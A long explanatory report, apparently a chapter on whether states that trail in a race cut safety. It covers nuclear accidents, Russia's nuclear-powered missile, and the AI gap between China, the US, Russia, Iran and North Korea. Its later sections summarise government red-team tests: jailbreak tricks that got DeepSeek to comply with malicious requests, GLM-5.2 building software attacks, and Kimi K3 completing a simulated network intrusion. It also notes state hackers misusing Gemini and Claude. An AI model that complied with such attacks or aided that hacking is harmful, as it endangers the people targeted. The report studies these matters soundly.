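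China's record is mixed. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead roughly 900 kilometres across its own territory, where a failure could have killed many people. The United States had run a similar test in 1962, but from a submarine and over the Pacific. Yet for decades China kept a small arsenal and stored its warheads away from its missiles. The US Defense Department now reports that China is building up its forces and working towards the ability to launch on warning of an attack. If so, China is accepting a greater risk of accidental war as it catches up. The view that states cut corners when they are behind predicts the opposite. China might reply that better American weapons have made its old forces easier to destroy.

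North Korea is much further behind and openly favours "always". A law it passed in 2022 calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. In 2017 one of its missiles failed soon after launch and apparently fell on the town of Tokchon. A government that expects to lose everything in a war acts this way. These actions fit the idea that very high enmity can make even a state that is far behind reckless, but they do not show that North Korea cut safety to finish sooner.

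No new nuclear state has had a known accident as serious as those of the United States, but this is weak evidence for Waltz's view because these states have had so few weapons. The US Defense Department's official list has 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Over those years, the US stockpile adds up to very roughly 600,000 warhead-years (one warhead kept for one year), or about one accident per 19,000 warhead-years.

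Pakistan has accumulated perhaps 2,500 warhead-years. At the American accident rate, it would be expected to have had about 0.13 accidents. Even if it were five times as accident-prone, it would have about a 50% chance of having had none. This calculation is only a rough guide, because accidents also depend on what a state does with its weapons, and the American ones mostly involved aircraft.

India, the stronger rival of Pakistan, caused the clearest recent missile accident in South Asia. In March 2022 it accidentally fired a cruise missile without a warhead into Pakistan. It later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures.

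### Russia's nuclear-powered missile

Burevestnik is a Russian cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which should allow it to fly for many hours and approach a target from any direction. President Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which the United States had been free to build since it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

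On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to between 4 and 16 times its usual level. Russia's nuclear agency said its staff had been testing a power source based on radioactive isotopes. In October, an American official told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a Burevestnik from the sea bed, where it had lain since a failed test in early 2018. Within days of the accident, some Russian monitoring stations stopped sending radiation data to the international body that watches for nuclear tests.

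Russia continued the programme. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, and in October 2025 his chief of general staff reported a 14,000-kilometre flight that lasted about 15 hours.

Russia is behind the United States in missile defence, but it can still destroy the United States. It has well over a thousand nuclear warheads on long-range missiles, while the United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop such missiles. Burevestnik is therefore insurance against much better American defences in the future, and perhaps also a bid for attention. When Putin announced it, he complained that nobody had listened to Russia and told other countries to listen now.

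No other country is known to be close to deploying a nuclear-powered missile, so Russia did not need to hurry to deploy one first. The danger comes mostly from the design, since any crash can scatter radioactive material. Russia knew of safer ways to get past missile defences, such as adding more warheads and decoys to its existing missiles. It appears to have accepted extra risk to gain a capability, and perhaps prestige, but no public evidence shows that it skipped precautions to save time.

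The United States also tried to develop a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Under Project Pluto, it built two reactors and ran them on the ground in Nevada between 1961 and 1964. It cancelled the project before any flight, partly because ordinary ICBMs could do the job and partly because nobody had found an acceptable place to test a flying reactor. The leading state thus avoided a risk that Russia later took, which supports the view that trailing states are less careful. But in 1964 no missile defence could stop American ICBMs, and the United States might have decided differently if one could.

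### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare programmes of the same age, because laggards usually have newer programmes than leaders, and people running a new programme make mistakes that they later learn to avoid. It would compare the Soviet plutonium plant in its second year with the American one in its second year, not with American practice in the same calendar year. Even then, stolen designs might have helped the Soviet managers, or poorer equipment might have hindered them.

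Researchers would also have to decide in advance which harms count. A death in a laboratory, a stray missile and an outbreak of disease are all accidents, but only some could become a shared disaster. Researchers would need to measure accidents relative to activity, such as the number of tests or warhead-years. They would also need to include states that gave up, such as Sweden and Switzerland, which looked into building nuclear weapons and stopped. A history of dangerous weapons programmes leaves these states out, which makes laggards as a group look more reckless than they were.

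The best evidence would come from following one government as its beliefs changed. Historians could compare American safety decisions just before and after November 1944 or September 1961, and look for documents in which officials weighed a safer option against a faster one. Compton's decision about the Chicago reactor shows that such evidence can exist. Historians would also have to look for it in periods when the government knew it was ahead.

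Secrecy biases all these comparisons. The United States has published a list of its nuclear accidents and opened many of its archives, so its mistakes are unusually well known. Pakistan and North Korea have done nothing similar. The United States, the leader, may look careless beside them only because it has disclosed more.

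## China, close behind the leaders in AI

Outsiders can study a trailing AI programme far more directly than a secret weapons plant. Most Chinese companies publish their best systems as *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so foreign governments can test their ability and safety. Judging by these tests, China is a few months behind the United States, and its models have weaker protection against misuse. China's position in the race is only one possible reason for the weaker protection.

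### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a gap of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's June model was similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

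| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, general ability (CAISI) | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking ability (CAISI) | June 2026 | about 4 months |
| Best open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | from January 2026 | 4 months on average |

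These figures cover only released models, so they miss any stronger ones that companies on either side keep to themselves.

The gap also depends on the test. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock to American leaders, who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind at hacking. The testers gave it 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and it never turned one into full control of the program. The best American models did so for 20 on average.

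Companies can train on material that resembles well-known tests, which makes their models look better than they are. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 61%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, but a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

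CAISI is not a neutral judge, since its work is, according to its parent agency NIST, part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI. But Epoch AI's estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that the British government's AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates a gap of three to twelve months in a report that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presents in Chinese.

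### Chips and copying

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage by using their computing power more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, released three months earlier, is about 16 times as high, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. Kimi scored five points lower than GPT-5 on the index, a smaller gap than the eight points between GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.5.

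Companies can also save effort through *distillation*, training a model on the output of a stronger one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts do not think this fully explains the companies' progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further, concluding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

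How much China copies also affects what would happen if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that China develops with its own chips, data and researchers from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. An American pause would slow China too if most of its abilities come from the United States, but China could soon overtake the American companies if most are home-grown. In Gan's model, China needed 12 months to close a six-month gap in the first case and 4.4 months in the second.

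### Whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence

China's main policy documents are mostly about using AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August, the government's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation, and sets no date for building superintelligence.

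*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing, judging by its public statements and behaviour. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who finds that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a strategy in which Chinese companies give away their models or charge little for them, so that wide use helps them improve the next version. Developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

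On the other side, the same commission recommended in 2024 that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University, argue that China is pursuing AGI by a different route. Their 2025 study of Wuhan, written with a colleague, describes plans to put AI into factories, streets and public services, where it could learn from the real world. If they are right, China's effort to spread AI through its economy is also part of a race to AGI.

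Some company heads are openly ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that China could not remain a follower forever. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

The government's treatment of chips is good evidence that it did not expect the race to reach a decisive finish soon. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to have, partly to build up domestic suppliers. A government that expected the race to be over in two years would probably have bought every chip it could, and would have had reason to stop its companies from publishing their best models. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States,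 and a secret programme would leave few public traces. The government could also change its mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

### What the state does about AI risk

China regulated chatbots earlier than most countries. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". The rules do not cover models that companies use only for research, so a company could train and test a dangerous model internally without breaking them.

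The government has sometimes relaxed its rules to help the industry. Regulators softened the Interim Measures between the April 2023 draft and the final text in July, dropping specified fines and weakening a requirement that a model's output be accurate. A general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the 2025 plan. These changes fit the idea that a trailing state gives up safety for speed, though leading states make similar concessions to business.

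Officials have paid increasing attention to more extreme risks over the same period. A national emergency plan issued in February 2025 lists AI alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks, and at the April Politburo session Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of human control over AI and the possibility of AI helping people make weapons. The framework is guidance and has no penalties.

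Open-weight models may be the clearest test of these concerns, because their makers cannot recall them after release. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reports that Beijing is weighing the security risks of such models against their benefits for innovation, and that analysts think the rules may change soon. If China restricted these models as they approached the frontier, it would be growing more careful as it caught up.

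Chinese military writers worry about unreliable AI too. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found many concerns about whether commanders could trust AI. Armed forces under tight Party control have another reason to dislike machines that act unpredictably. But articles are weak evidence of what the military will deploy. The Center for a New American Security report attributes the limited military use of advanced Chinese models to their power needs and slow responses, practical obstacles that engineers may overcome.

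Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

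The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement from September 2026 between President Trump and six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. China is not a party to it. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, audits help only by increasing safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. So the accord would leave American companies racing each other even if China were far behind.

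The second agreement does involve China. A few days before the accord, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The agreement did not commit China to any limit on superintelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government statement that says "AI".

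China has shown more interest in international AI institutions than the Trump administration has. It signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. But a trailing state stands to gain from institutions that share the leader's technology, and China's proposals would not limit how capable models can be.

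### What tests of Chinese models find

In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved building attacks on software. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

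The American models in the safeguard tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which was about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2's weaker protection can't be explained by its being too limited to need it. The comparison favours the American models in one respect, because CAISI tested them with their companies' extra filters but ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers without any filters from Z.ai. This is a realistic test of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same, but it may understate how careful Z.ai is with its own customers.

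In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's own researchers rated the safety of their R1 model on its own as moderate, and considerably better with the company's filters added.

Chinese companies have made promises about safety but have published little to show that they keep them. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made domestic commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. Yet Z.ai reported no results for its model GLM-5.2 on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking. The most detailed Chinese safety framework, published in 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, defines "red lines" for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

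Independent ratings put only some American companies ahead of Chinese ones on safety. In the December 2025 *AI Safety Index* by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received some form of D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. The three companies usually considered the leaders scored best, and trailing companies in both countries scored about equally badly. Being behind may be part of the reason, but the leaders are also richer and have had more time to build safety teams. The index also gives credit for published policies, which Chinese companies have less tradition of producing.

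### Separating haste from other causes

The safeguards could be weak for reasons other than a decision to trade safety for speed. A shortage of chips leaves less computing power for safety research and for running filters. Z.ai is also small, with 2025 revenue of $105 million. But investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could probably have afforded to test its model for dangerous knowledge and publish the results.

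Lack of skill is also a poor explanation. None of 31 publicly known attacks made GLM-5.2 obey instructions hidden in an email or document, and Chinese companies train their models to avoid forbidden political subjects. They clearly know how to make a model refuse or resist. Their protections are strongest against failures that customers or the government would notice and weakest where the victims would be strangers. This points to different priorities, and an American company with the same customers and regulators might share them.

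Part of the weakness is a choice under the test used earlier, which was whether a state or company knew of a safer option and could carry it out. Before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025, OpenAI removed some dangerous material from the training data and deliberately trained a harmful version of the model to see how much damage an attacker could do. Chinese developers could read about these methods. It is harder to tell whether they skipped them to save time, to save money or because they didn't think the danger was serious, since no public document records such a decision.

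Whether to publish a model's weights is a bigger decision than how well to train it to refuse harmful requests, because users can remove the refusals afterwards. China's position in the race probably does affect this decision. A company that is behind, short of chips and barred from some foreign markets can win users by giving its model away. Meta did much the same when it trailed OpenAI. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that companies have now begun to profit from it. If so, the companies are accepting more risk to gain market share, which is different from trying to reach superintelligence first.

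Open release also means that a laggard can be the first to spread a dangerous ability, even if it is never the first to build one. This complicates the idea that imitators are safe because others have already done the same thing without disaster. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done this, but Kimi K3 was about to be released in a form that anyone could run without the developer's safeguards. A laggard only six months behind also learns little from watching whether the leader's models prove safe.

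### Capability and enmity

China is clearly close enough to the leaders to count as a near laggard, but it may not yet be the "frustrated but capable" laggard of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which takes safety risks because its existing technology might win the race. Today, releasing a model that is six months behind can't win the race. That would change if models could do most AI research, because a government might then hope to leap ahead by using an untested model to develop better ones.

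Enmity is harder to estimate, and disagreement about China's aims is largely disagreement about how strong it is. If Beijing sees AI as a tool for raising productivity, an American lead is unwelcome but tolerable. If it thinks the United States could use superintelligence to disarm China or overthrow the Party, losing is close to the worst outcome. In the original worked example, the near laggard started to gamble at a middling level of enmity, so a modest shift in Chinese leaders' beliefs about AI could change their behaviour even if the gap stayed the same.

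| View of the laggard | What it predicts for China | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts safety to catch up | Weaker precautions and looser rules | Weak safeguards against misuse and some looser rules, but growing official concern about extreme risks |
| An insecure ruler gambles | A rushed project to save the ruler | No sign of one |
| It copies | Cheap versions of proven technology, with efforts to spread them widely | Strong evidence, including distillation |
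| It gives up | Shrinking programmes | The opposite |
| It sabotages the leader | Attacks on American AI projects | No known attack meant to slow American AI |

The copying view fits China best, but it predicts little about how safe the copies will be. Gambling for resurrection fits worst, because Xi has no visible rival and ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018. The corner-cutting view fits China's AI companies better than it fits the state.

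Some evidence suggests that safeguards have improved as China has caught up. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 refused most such requests about hacking. Because the tests and companies differ, this only weakly supports the claim that laggards become safer as they close the gap. It is stronger evidence against the idea that narrowing the gap must make a laggard careless.

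### China's closeness as a reason for American haste

In several race models, a close rival makes the leader less careful, and American officials and companies cite China when they argue against restrictions. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The following month, OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek's progress showed the American lead was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". OpenAI and Anthropic have also tied parts of their safety policies to the actions of competitors, who are mostly American.

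China's closeness to the leaders may matter less than these statements suggest. The congressional commission called for an AI Manhattan Project in November 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. Technology companies gain from lighter regulation whatever China does, much as the US Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles. To show that China's progress causes haste, researchers would need to find safety tests or release dates that American companies changed after a Chinese advance such as Kimi K3, rather than rely on public statements.

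ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes concern about AI in both the United States and China, even as China closed the gap. Within weeks the two governments had agreed to talk, but days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

American policy could also become less cautious by copying China. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) suggests that the American strategy of focusing on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. The House Homeland Security Committee recommends building an American alternative. If that leads companies to publish stronger models, they will be unable to withdraw them or keep their safeguards in place, even if nobody reaches superintelligence any sooner.

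In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much better chip than those previously allowed. Washington would probably not have allowed this if it regarded losing to China as almost as bad as disaster, since China is its closest rival and chips are the main thing China lacks.

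## Russia, Iran and North Korea, far behind in AI

The United States sells some AI chips to China but tries to keep them from Russia, Iran and North Korea. All three are hostile to the United States and far behind it in AI. Some race models allow a state with no chance of winning to wait or quit, and these models predict that such states will not gamble on building frontier AI. But all three can use AI that others have built, for example in drones or cyberattacks, and they can take risks with it even if their own research is weak.

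### What Russia can build itself

Russia has the strongest AI industry of the three. In November 2026 the state-controlled bank Sber released GigaChat 4. Sber says the largest version can work alone for several hours and take more than a hundred steps in a row. Компьютерра's *«Сбер» представил две модели GigaChat 4* (2026) reports that anyone can download its weights. Experts quoted by Vedomosti put the cost of developing it at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–70 million.

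According to IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), journalists at Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except Sber's GigaChat use Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, acknowledges this and says that starting from Qwen's weights cut its training time about tenfold. Sber's developers admit that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, inspired GigaChat.

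Estimates of Russia's lag vary widely. Компьютерра reports that Sber's head, German Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and Chinese models about six months behind American ones. That would put Russia about a year behind the United States, but Gref has an interest in giving a low figure. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts the lag at three to five years. Both could be roughly right, because a company that starts from Chinese weights can offer a model almost as good as China's without being able to develop the next one itself. The longer estimate is probably closer to the true capability gap.

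The table compares Russia's resources with those of a few American companies. The funding figures come from a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, and the rest from IntelliNews.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1.5–2.5 billion for AI hardware, all companies | $635–665 billion in capital spending for 2026, four companies |
| Data-centre power | 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, whole country | 1.3 gigawatts, one xAI site |
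| Venture funding in 2024 | about $30 million, all AI companies | over $6 billion, OpenAI alone |

The four American companies are spending 250 to 440 times as much as all the Russian ones combined, although the American total includes buildings and equipment for purposes other than AI.

Russia can't easily close this gap with money. Its main AI supercomputers predate the heavier sanctions that followed its 2022 invasion of Ukraine and mostly use older Nvidia chips, according to ifeng's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Grey-market server imports have fallen from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, IntelliNews reports. Russia hopes to make 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030. Speakers at a Russian conference in September agreed that the shortage of computing power would widen the gap, according to BFM.

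Some Russians are more optimistic. In IEP's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026), a Russian economist calls Russia a secondary AI power because its cloud providers have about as many clusters of AI chips as Singapore's or Japan's. But the number of clusters is a poor guide to their size.

### Iran and North Korea have less to work with

In 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, ordered a national AI effort. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* finds that sanctions and isolation have severely limited that effort. According to The National (2025), Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for Nvidia chips and cannot use the big American cloud companies. Power cuts make large data centres even harder to run.

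Iran's government unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Iran International reports that officials praised its open-source design because it would keep working under sanctions, and that they planned to release the final version in March 2026. The war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February that year. Officials have also promised a national centre for AI chips, but Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quotes a vice-president warning of a delay "due to the country's circumstances".

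Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's lag in AI on weak property rights and the concentration of power in a few hands, which may be bigger obstacles than sanctions. Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, with local versions of Amazon and Uber, until members of the elite seized the companies and many entrepreneurs gave up. If Kiselev is right, neither Russia nor Iran could catch up just by hurrying, so cutting safety would gain them little.

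North Korea is the hardest of the three to assess. United Nations sanctions restrict its imports of electronics, and it is short of electricity. In a 2024 study for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim describes North Korean research on using machine learning in war games and nuclear reactor safety. There is no public evidence that the country has trained a large general-purpose model. It could download foreign models, but outsiders don't know how many it could run.

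### What the three governments say and spend

In 2017 President Putin told Russian students that "whoever leads in AI will rule the world" (Dubow, 2026, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*). He also said, in remarks that are quoted much less often, that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead.

Russia has not spent as if its ruler took the famous sentence literally and saw losing the AI race as close to the worst outcome. Its companies have $1.5–2.5 billion for AI hardware, which is 1–1.6% of the roughly 12.9 trillion roubles that the government planned to spend on defence in 2026.

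Putin now talks mostly about independence and everyday use. In November 2025 he said that Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems". A year later he said that Russia would try to spread AI throughout the economy and people's lives, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the Kremlin hopes AI will make up for a shortage of workers. Some officials still speak of a race. When parliament considered a new AI law in July 2026, the head of the responsible committee named China, the United States and Russia as the three competing countries.

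Russia's AI law suggests that the government wants control more than either safety or speed. Developers can get state support and perhaps protected markets if they meet requirements on Russian ownership, data storage and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, find that the law does less to manage the risks of AI than to support and control the companies. Natalya Kasperskaya, a prominent software executive, complained that it ignored security altogether. One would expect a country rushing to catch up to have weak safety rules, but not ownership and data rules that could slow its companies down.

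Russia's small AI budget is only weak evidence that it has chosen restraint, because it could not buy many more advanced chips if it tried. North Korea's case is a little more informative, because it has had money to spend. In February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, as much as the lower estimate of Russia's entire AI hardware budget. UN investigators have found that such thefts help fund North Korea's weapons programmes. There is no sign that the government has put comparable sums into training AI, though it would also have trouble getting the chips.

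This doesn't mean the three countries have given up on AI. IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports that Russian companies' use of AI chips in the cloud rose 507% in the year to the first half of 2026. Russian businesses are also quickly adopting Chinese models, which are cheap and can run on computers inside Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Imitators behave this way when second-rate technology is still worth having. A Russian chatbot too weak to win a race to superintelligence can still answer a bank's customers, and no foreign government can switch it off.

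### Whether a threatened ruler would bet on AI

Kim Jong Un would probably stay in power even if North Korea lost the AI race, so he doesn't appear to meet the conditions for gambling for resurrection. His family has ruled since 1948, he has nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, and lagging in AI has not visibly weakened him. Putin has more to fear from the war in Ukraine than from American AI. He might take great risks to avoid losing it, but an AI model that reached the frontier in 2030 would probably come too late to help.

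Iran's ruler comes closest. He has good reason to think that foreign enemies could remove him, because American and Israeli strikes killed his predecessor, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war. In November 2026 President Trump threatened to resume bombing Iran after the New Year, according to Vedomosti.

A frontier AI programme would be a poor bet for a ruler who had a 30% chance of losing power each year. If the programme took ten years, he would have less than a 3% chance of still ruling when it succeeded. If he instead developed a new drone in one year, he would have a 70% chance of still ruling when it was ready. The AI programme would also need big data centres, which enemy aircraft could destroy.

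Iran's use of AI fits this reasoning. Recorded Future lists Iran's priorities as cyber operations, influence campaigns, intelligence and military systems, and repression at home. In October 2026 the new supreme leader called for more use of AI to strengthen security (The National, *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security*, 2026). Better surveillance could, within months, help a ruler survive an uprising, even if the country stays behind the United States in AI.

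### Weapons with borrowed parts

Recognising a vehicle from a drone takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems. More than half came from companies based in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. Chinese companies made less than 9%, but China matters more as a supply route. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study, found that 67% of the supplies for three drones that Russia uses had passed through China.

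Dubow says that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. He thinks this may be the first time Russia used a drone that relied entirely on onboard AI to decide what to attack. Kontur, writing in October, knew of no fully autonomous Russian drones, although many can recognise targets or steer themselves for the last part of a flight. The two may partly disagree about definitions. People would disagree about whether to call a drone fully autonomous if a person sends it to an area and it picks a target there.

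If Dubow's account is right, Russia accepted a risk that a human operator might have prevented, but probably not because it lags in frontier AI. Russia and Ukraine both jam radio signals, so a drone that can attack without a radio link is valuable to either side, and Ukraine also uses drones that can lock on to a target by themselves. Dubow describes Russia as becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war. It may not be behind in that narrower race, so its conduct there is poor evidence of how lagging states behave.

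A ruler who would never risk a shared disaster could still use autonomous drones, because the likely victims of an accident are foreign civilians. Suppose the drones raise the ruler's chance of winning a war by two percentage points, but carry a 10% chance of an accident that is 1% as bad for the ruler as losing the war. If losing the war counts as a loss of 1, the expected gain is 0.02 and the expected loss from an accident is only 0.001.

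Iran and North Korea advertise similar weapons. *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026), by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, describes AI in missile guidance, drone swarms and air defence. North Korean media showed Kim watching a test of AI-equipped attack drones in March 2025. Outsiders have few ways to check how well these weapons work, and both governments gain by exaggerating their capabilities.

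Clear cases of caution are harder to find. Kontur reports that Russian state companies are working on drone swarms, but it found no case of their use in practice, which could as easily reflect technical problems as restraint. In September 2026 Iran warned that AI could bring an "invisible dictatorship" and raised concerns about its use in warfare, according to PressTV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026). The United States had been using AI in its attacks on Iran since February, so Iran had reason to object to military AI even if it had no concerns about its own.

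States at war have also begun to attack data centres, a tactic that race theorists discuss as a way to stop a rival's AI project. Ukrainian drones struck sites run by Sber and Yandex in October 2026. The Moscow Times reports that the sites held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity and that full repairs could take six months. In March, Amazon had reported drone damage to three of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the Iran war. There is no evidence that either attacker wanted to slow AI research, but a state with no hope of building frontier AI may still be able to damage the data centres that run it.

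### Cyberattacks with copied tools

Hackers can use foreign AI without building their own. Fortune (2026) reports that Google found Iranian hackers had used its Gemini model to gather information on targets, write more convincing phishing messages and help build hacking tools. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* reports that Anthropic found Iranian users using Claude for domestic surveillance, malware and research into targeting American naval forces.

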